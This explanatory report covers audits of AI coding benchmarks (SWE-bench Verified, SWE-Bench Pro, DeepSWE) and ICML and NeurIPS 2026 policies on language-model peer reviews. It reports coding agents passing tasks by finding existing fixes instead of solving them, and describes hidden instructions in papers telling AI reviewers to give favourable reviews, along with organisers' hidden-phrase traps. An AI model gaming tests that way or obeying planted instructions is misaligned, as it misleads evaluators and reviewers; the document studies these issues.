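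The limit isn't exact, because a model can sometimes guess what a hidden test requires. But OpenAI had found that its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points. In one of them, from Django, the tests require an `edit_only` option that the description does not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 guessed correctly that this option was added around Django 4.1. The model had learned about Django's later history in training and used it to meet the unclear requirement.

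Scores have since gone well past the ceiling. AI Tech Connect's *What just happened on the coding-agent leaderboard* lists 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Even if that model solved all 418 tasks outside the faulty group, it must also have passed about 51 of the 82 faulty ones. The score alone can't show whether it remembered the fixes or has become very good at guessing how a project's programmers would write them.

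OpenAI also looked for memorised answers directly. It had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, adjusting its approach based on their answers. All three could recite some of the material. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from a fix to the astronomy library Astropy word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of a Django task, reproduced the exact change to the code. Because GPT-5 had the reference solutions and could have leaked hints, a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The results show that contamination reached models from three companies, but not how much it raised their scores, because OpenAI did not say how many tasks each model could recite.

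OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

While the audit had looked for correct patches that failed the tests, the evaluation organisation METR looked for patches that passed but weren't good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents may have been capable of better work, because unlike human programmers they had no chance to revise their patches in response to comments. But a score of 60% on Verified did not mean that a model could deal with 60% of a project's issues.

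### SWE-Bench Pro, from recommendation to retraction

OpenAI told developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead. The data company Scale AI had released it in September 2025, and *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) presented it as a harder and more realistic successor. It has 1,865 problems, of which 731 are public and come from 11 projects. Others come from startups' private code. For the public tasks, Scale AI chose projects whose licences require anyone who distributes software based on the code to share their own code too. It hoped this would discourage companies from training on the tasks. People also wrote a list of requirements for each task, including the names of any new functions, which should have prevented failures like the one in Pylint.

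The best models scored about 23% on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks at launch, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public*. Eight months later the top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. Part of that rise probably came from more generous test conditions, since Claude Sonnet 4, which is older than the benchmark, scored 42.7% with up to 250 steps and no cost limit, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* project page.

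*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's recommendation, urged readers not to follow it. The post reports an audit of 100 random tasks, done with the help of Claude. The most common problem was that the tests barely checked the feature in question. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address.

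Another task required a wrong answer. The software, Flipt, has an operator that should return "true" if a value is not in a list. Its programmers at first made it do the reverse by mistake, and the benchmark uses tests from before they fixed it. The list 5, 3.14159, 4 does not contain 3, so the right answer is "true", but the test requires "false".

A commenter on the post described an audit of the whole set, which found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. The commenter had reported this to the benchmark's maintainers on GitHub and received no reply.

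In May 2026 the startup Datacurve published a more formal criticism. VentureBeat reported that the company ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 randomly chosen tasks and had a language model judge the patches. According to that model, the benchmark's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The model can also misjudge patches, so these aren't true error rates. All 900 attempts were on the same 30 tasks, so a few bad tasks could have changed the result considerably.

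OpenAI then ran its own audit of Pro and withdrew its recommendation on 8 July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on their instructions, tests and the models' attempts. AI agents investigated each suspicious task several times, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each task and counted 249 broken ones (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, though any broken tasks that the filter missed would raise that figure.

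For 9.4% of Pro's tasks, the issue the engineers named most often was weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass. Another 25% or so had other main faults, mostly ones that make a correct solution fail. By the same reasoning as for Verified, a model that solved only the fair tasks and the weakly tested ones would score around 75%, but the top score was already 80.3%.

Pro had also passed peer review by then, since ICML accepted *SWE-Bench Pro* for 2026, but reviewers usually judge only the paper.

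### What the auditors stood to gain

None of the companies involved was neutral. Datacurve sells training data for coding models, and it published its criticism together with a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. In the conference talk *DeepSWE*, Shi (2026), who works for Datacurve, says that the new benchmark has replaced Pro in the coding index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Scale AI provides evaluation services to the developers whose models it ranks. OpenAI competes on all these benchmarks, and its GPT-5.5 came first on DeepSWE with 70%, sixteen points ahead of the best model from another company. But OpenAI had created Verified and recommended Pro, so both of its audits were embarrassing to publish.

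The criticism of Pro is convincing mainly because people with different interests agreed. A forum commenter, a competitor of Scale AI and a former supporter of the benchmark each concluded that a large share of its tasks or grades were wrong. Scale AI later largely agreed.

DeepSWE was also audited within days of its release. Its 113 tasks are new, so models have no published fixes to memorize, and its tests check what a program does, not how it is written. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran each task's reference solution through that task's tests, a check that cost less than a dollar. At first all 113 failed because of a fault in Kim's own setup. After Kim fixed it, four still failed. The cause could be a broken task, an unreliable test or a change in the software since release, but a developer could have found all four before publishing.

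### Agents that found the answers

Some agents passed tasks by finding an existing answer instead of working one out. Datacurve's review put the share of such runs on Pro at more than 12% for two Claude models, about 1% for Google's Gemini models and zero for two GPT models. The agents could find the fixes because of how Scale AI had set up the tasks. A working programmer would welcome an existing fix, but a score that includes these passes doesn't measure what the benchmark is supposed to measure. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro for this reason before OpenAI's retraction.

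Copying published solutions can raise a model's score substantially. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, mention a leading model that copied them in 351 of the tasks it passed. When copying was blocked, the model still passed 237 of those tasks, so about a third of the passes had depended on copying. Dan and colleagues also cite another team's repair of the benchmark, in which blocking access to the answers turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes.

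Agents also cheat on benchmarks other than SWE-bench. The security company Dreadnode reported in 2026 that agents passed 41.5% of a set of cybersecurity tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were not genuine. A report from December 2026 found that the newest models cheat less. Such counts include only detected cheating, and benchmark builders still have to prevent agents from accessing the answers.

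### Scale AI's repair

Scale AI responded in October 2026, three months after OpenAI's retraction. Together with the AI company Reflection AI, it reviewed all 731 public tasks and released SWE-Bench Pro V2. AI agents did the first checks. In their last round, they compared the instructions with the tests, studied failed attempts and flagged 200 tasks. (The count of 200 in OpenAI's first review is unrelated.) Scale AI then hired 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours reviewing every flagged task.

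The engineers required each instruction to mention every behaviour the hidden tests check, without giving away how the reference solution achieves it. They corrected faulty instructions and generally threw out tasks with faulty tests. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, then wrote a program from the corrected instruction alone. If that program failed the hidden tests, the correction was not good enough.

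One task is to list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the program passes the test only if it uses the name of the application's folder without the ".app" ending, such as "Sample", but the instruction didn't say to remove the ending. Models reasonably used "Sample.app" and failed. After the engineers added the missing detail, all five systems in the comparison solved the task, which none had solved before.

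Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the original set. That share includes tasks that weren't necessarily unfair. In 223 cases they changed only the files that run the tests, for example so that a fault elsewhere in the project could no longer affect the result.

On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, and the lowest of the 11 systems tested scores 87.2%. Dan and colleagues accept that small differences between the top scores no longer reflect ability. They recommend the full set for comparing cheaper models and the cost of running them, and offer 51 harder tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. They note that the fixes were public before developers trained these models, so memorization may explain some of the near-perfect scores.

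Tests can also pass patches that don't meet a task's requirements. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks, including Verified, the original Pro and DeepSWE. For each attempt, an AI agent compared the patch with the instruction and wrote new tests for anything the patch seemed to have missed. It kept a test only if the reference solution passed it. A second agent then checked that the instruction asked for the behaviour being tested. By this standard, 1,545 of the passes (34.4%) violated the task's requirements. Counting these as failures lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

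That corrected rate probably understates ability, because the method removes undeserved passes but does not restore correct solutions that unfair tests rejected. It also relies on a language model to decide what an instruction requires. Still, every rejected patch fails a test that anyone can rerun, so these verdicts are easier to check than a judge's opinion.

### "No leaderboard without an audit trail"

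Ganhotra thinks the main failure was that scores circulated without any record of how sound the tests were. The article proposes a norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", under which whoever publishes a score would also have to publish:

- how people reviewed the tasks, and what they removed
- any details that the tests require but the instructions leave out
- what the benchmark's builders did to prevent leaks
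- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

OpenAI's own audits would not meet this standard. OpenAI published its conclusions about Pro but not its verdict on each task. If it had published those verdicts, Scale AI's engineers could have started from them, and outsiders could now check how closely the two reviews agree.

Scale AI's engineers spent about two hours on each flagged task, or 404 hours in total. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, that would cost about $40,000, not counting computing or the staff who ran the project. This is a small sum for a company that trains leading models, but a large one for a university group like the one that built SWE-bench. An audit also goes out of date. Scale AI's review found 39 faults only because the tests had rejected reasonable solutions written by a strong model, so better models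 will probably expose more.

Openness also has a drawback, because once someone publishes that a Pylint test requires a function called `get_annotation`, future models can learn how to pass it. Benchmark builders could avoid this by withholding such details until they retire a task, but in the meantime readers would have to trust the builders' summary.

Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't inspect. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on its "Expert-SWE (Internal)" test, up from 68.5% for the previous model, but didn't say what the test contained or who had checked it. The maker of the code editor Cursor also promoted a model with scores on its own benchmark. A company could report how many tasks it had reviewed and how many it had rejected without revealing the tasks themselves.

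Some developers have begun to disclose problems in footnotes while still publishing the scores. OpenAI added a note about evidence of memorisation to GPT-5.5's score on Pro, and Anthropic added a similar note to Claude Opus 4.7's scores on Verified and Pro.

Newer announcements rely on other tests. Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.5 gives scores of 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 54.4% on FrontierCode, according to CodeSOTA's *Agent evaluation* (2026), which warns that the amount of reasoning used differed between tests. Epoch AI now follows DeepSWE, but takes the scores from Datacurve's leaderboard instead of running the tests itself.

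## ICML 2026: language models in peer review

ICML caught 506 of its 2026 reviewers using language models after they had agreed not to, and it rejected 497 papers as a penalty. Language models had become able to write fluent reviews just as the big conferences were running short of reviewers.

### More papers than willing reviewers

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* by Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped to organise the conference. Reviewers for the main track in 2026 wrote about 91,000 reviews, an average of more than five each. In the blog post *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, an area chair describes having to find time for 16 papers around a job and at weekends.

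Volunteers alone can't meet this demand, so ICML makes authors review. The programme chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, explain the rules in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*. For each paper, the authors must nominate one of themselves as a "reciprocal reviewer", and anyone who submits four or more papers must review or help to run the conference. Reviewers who neglect their duties can have all their own papers rejected. The rules supply more reviewers, but some would rather not review and could use a language model to write their reviews.

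Some authors tried to exploit this. In 2025 researchers found papers containing invisible text that instructed any language model reading them to give a favourable review. *Hey, Neurips and ICML*, a post on a statistics blog, traces the idea to two sources from late 2024 that were meant to expose the weakness, not to cheat. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that such prompts had appeared in published papers by November 2026.

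### The 21% estimate for ICLR 2026

In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) checked the public reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions for AI-generated text, using software from Pangram, a company that sells AI-text detection. The software sorts texts into five classes, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half.

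As a control, Emi ran the same software on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. It classed none of them as fully AI-generated, so it seldom mistakes purely human writing for AI writing. But this control does not test how the software classifies reviews that people write with some help from AI.

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested that case. They took human reviews from 2017 and earlier and had language models produce versions with different amounts of human input. In their harder test, Pangram labelled these shares of the reviews as "AI":

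| How the review was written | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|
| By a person alone | 0% |
| By a person, then polished by a model | 3.1% |
| By a model, expanding a person's main points | 92.6% |
| By a model, from the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97.0% |

Even if every ICLR reviewer had used a model to polish their reviews, an error rate of 3% would explain only about three of the 21 percentage points. Reviewers who formed their own opinions and had a model write them up could account for many more of those points. The estimate is therefore good evidence that language models wrote much of the text, but weaker evidence that they judged the papers.

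Emi thinks reviewers used language models to judge the papers, because reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports an average score of 4.4 for fully AI-generated reviews and about 4.1 for human-written ones. If reviewers had used models only to express their own opinions, Emi would expect the averages to match. But lenient or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use a model, which would produce the same gap.

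ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. After the complaints, ICLR announced that it would use detectors only to pick out suspicious papers and reviews. Area chairs would then look for concrete faults, such as false claims or invented references. Reviewers who had posted very poor reviews could have their own papers rejected.

This approach punishes bad reviews regardless of how they were written, so a detector's mistake does little harm. But it takes more of the area chairs' time and would probably miss vague reviews that contain nothing false.

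### Two policies at ICML

ICML banned language models from reviewing in 2025. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, describe how two surveys changed the organisers' approach. The organisers first surveyed 1,100 past reviewers, and 150 replied. The survey offered a choice between two levels of limited use, and several respondents asked why a complete ban was not an option. The organisers therefore surveyed 500 other reviewers and received 74 replies.

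In the second survey, about 40% strongly preferred a ban on language models when reviewing, while about 30% strongly preferred being allowed some use. About half would require a ban for their own papers. Across the surveys, around 70% said they were likely to use a model to polish their writing. With 74 replies, the margin of error on the 40% figure is about 11 points, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. In the actual choices, authors required a ban for 29% of papers, and only 16% of reviewers preferred one.

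The organisers decided to run two policies side by side. ICML defines them as follows:

- *Policy A* bans language models at every stage, apart from incidental use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers.
- *Policy B* lets reviewers use them to understand the paper, find related work and polish a finished review. Reviewers may not ask a model to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions or write the review.

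If authors required Policy A for their paper, it went only to reviewers working under Policy A. Those authors had to accept the same ban in their own reviewing. Half of the reviewers said they would accept either policy, which gave the organisers enough people to match everyone. The organisers did not assign Policy A to any reviewer who had asked for Policy B.

### Two hidden phrases

Enforcing Policy A was harder. The organisers used a method from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, which works like this:

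1. The organisers compile a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they draw two phrases at random and hide an instruction in the PDF telling a language model to use both in its review. A person reading the page doesn't see it.
3. If a reviewer gives the PDF to a model, the model usually obeys, and a careless reviewer copies the phrases into the review.
4. A program searches each review for its paper's two phrases, and a person checks every match.

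The human check was there to protect reviewers who had noticed the hidden instruction and mentioned it in their review.

A detector that judges writing style can repeatedly flag the same innocent person, because some people write like a language model. The organisers chose the phrases at random, so nobody's style could match them systematically. The dictionary contains about 14 billion pairs of phrases, so the chance of drawing any given pair is below one in ten billion.

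The chance of a false match is larger than that, because an ordinary review will contain some of the phrases anyway. Suppose each honest review contained eight of them. The probability that both hidden phrases were among the eight would be

(8/170,000) × (7/169,999) ≈ 1 in 500 million

Across the roughly 53,000 reviews under Policy A, the chance of even one false match would be about 0.0001. The organisers published the same figure but did not explain how they had calculated it. With one hidden phrase per paper instead of two, the same assumption gives two or three false matches.

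### What the organisers found

On 18 March 2026 the chairs announced the results in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues. They found both phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers working under Policy A. They deleted these reviews. They removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of each person's reviews contained the phrases. They desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because each paper's reciprocal reviewer was one of the 506.

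The first version of the announcement attributed the 497 rejected papers to all 506 reviewers. On 26 March, eight days after announcing the penalties, the chairs corrected the number of reviewers to 398 and left the number of papers unchanged. The other 108 reviewers were not reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration, so they had no paper rejected this way. The chairs added the error probability of 0.0001 in the same update.

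The count is a poor measure of how common the practice was. Reviewers could avoid detection by removing the instruction, rewriting the text or typing in their own summary of the paper, and the detection method was public for almost the whole review period. The organisers acknowledged that they might catch only the most careless users. In their tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

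Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers anonymously in July. Of the respondents who said they had worked under Policy A, 22.5% admitted using a language model. The survey excluded reviewers caught by the hidden phrases, who made up roughly 5% of those under the policy. The detector Pangram classed only about half of a sample of Policy A reviews as human-written. The respondents were volunteers and the detector makes mistakes, but both results suggest that most reviewers who used a language model were not caught.

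The organisers also did not judge the quality of the 795 reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Some may have been careful reviews by people who had read the paper. In the survey, people who admitted improper or doubtful use often blamed their workload or said they were unsure where the limits were.

### Is it fair to punish the co-authors?

The strongest argument for rejecting the papers is that reviewing is an exchange. Each submission uses up about four reviews, and its authors nominate one of themselves to review other papers in return. If that person hands the job to a language model, the group hasn't done its share of the reviewing. The flagged reviewers had agreed to the ban, and ICML had warned that breaking the policy could get their submissions rejected. There are few other ways to punish someone who didn't want to review in the first place, since deleting the reviews does that person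 no harm.

But the co-authors had broken no rule, and because reviews are confidential, they could not have checked what their colleague was doing. If the rejected papers were typical, ICML would have accepted around 130 of them, and a student may need that acceptance far more than the senior colleague who broke the rule. The penalty was also uneven, since the 108 flagged reviewers without a paper at stake lost only their reviews, while some of the others lost more than one paper.

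Confusion about the rules is a weaker excuse. Marie Soulière of the publisher Frontiers, quoted in Library Learning Space (2026), thinks the case shows that researchers need clear guidance on responsible AI use. In the July survey, nearly 10% of reviewers were unsure which policy they had worked under. But the survey came two months after the reviewing, and ICML had shown reviewers a reminder on every paper. Policy A was also easy to follow for anyone who remembered it.

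ICML's rule is defensible because the authors knew about the exchange and chose their own reviewer. Barring the offender from submitting to the next conference would be fairer, because co-authors would know about the ban before they began a paper together, instead of losing one they had already finished. But a delayed penalty might deter people less, and the organisers would have to keep a list of offenders from year to year.

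### The dispute at NeurIPS

In 2026, NeurIPS also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers. Its rules allowed reviewers to use chatbots for background research but not to upload the confidential papers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that several reviewers objected publicly.

Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, found the instructions after converting a PDF into a Word document. Auer assumed the authors had planted them and rejected the paper, but withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper. Other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason without discovering the mistake. The organisers said they were telling everyone who reported a prompt not to penalise the paper.

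More broadly, Auer objects that a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in the reviewers' copy of her own paper. She called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that would not solve the larger problems of peer review.

Nihar Shah, who was ICML's scientific integrity chair and helped develop the method, replied that hidden prompts were workable and had identified hundreds of offenders. Shah reported "overwhelming support" from researchers who were tired of colleagues pasting in machine-written reviews. Several respondents to the ICML survey also praised the method, but some of them called it "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could get around it.

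NeurIPS may also have had weaker protection against false accusations. The phrases in its prompts included "The claims of the paper" and "This work addresses the central challenge", which a person could easily write. ICML's low error rate depended on drawing each pair of phrases at random from a huge list, and wouldn't hold for a short list of common phrases. The NeurIPS organisers declined to discuss the details, so outsiders can't calculate the risk.

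In the separate track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, NeurIPS used Pangram to check the submissions themselves. Authors could use AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. The organisers rejected 178 papers (18.4%) outright. For another 123, they asked for proof, such as earlier drafts, that the authors had done the substantial work. They based 77 of the outright rejections on the score alone, because Pangram had flagged at least 90% of the paper's passages. Saha and colleagues think simple polishing is unlikely to produce such a score if the detector's errors are independent. But an author's style could mislead the detector in many passages of the same paper. Detection based on random phrases avoids this problem.

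### Do language models make reviews better or worse?

ICML used its two policies to run an experiment. Authors of 16,877 papers had allowed Policy B, and the organisers moved a random tenth of these papers to Policy A. Kim and colleagues compared the results:

| | Policy A (ban) | Policy B (some use allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
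| Reviewers' confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |
| Area chairs' rating, from −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.05 | +0.03 |

Policy B reviews were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Adjusting for length removed about half of the difference in ratings. The adjustment matters because an earlier experiment at NeurIPS found that padding a review with useless text raised its ratings.

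In a second comparison, the organisers randomly assigned reviewers to a policy and looked at 940 papers that had reviews from both groups. Policy B reviews were again longer, but area chairs rated the two groups almost equally. The average scores differed by 0.002 points, with a margin of error of about 0.07.

The experiment shows that allowing limited use did little harm or good at this conference. It can't show that machine-written reviews are harmless, because many people ignored the rules. Pangram classed 48% of reviews as human-written in the group under the ban and 35% in the other group, a gap of 13 percentage points. If AI involvement raised scores by 0.3 points, the difference Emi saw at ICLR, the two groups' averages would differ by only about 0.04, which the second comparison could not have detected.

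Language models may help more by commenting on a review than by writing one. Kim and colleagues describe a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, covering more than 20,000 reviews, in which a model suggested improvements to reviews that people had drafted. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their text. The revised reviews were longer, and judges who did not know which reviews had been revised found them more informative. Models can also find errors that people miss. In a test at another machine-learning conference, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw researchers had planted, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws.

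About 76% of reviewers who used language models at ICML said the models saved them time, and the same share said their reviews were better. Both figures are self-reported, and area chairs saw at most a small improvement in the reviews. Many reviewers who avoided them thought the models' criticisms were shallow or wanted to form their own judgement. Some feared that authors would start writing for machines.

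Surveys and detectors can't reliably show what reviewers asked a model to do. *ai reviewing experiment* describes a trial NeurIPS designed for its 2026 conference that records every exchange between reviewers and the model. Volunteers review without a model, with one they can use freely, or with one that comes with structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which group they came from.
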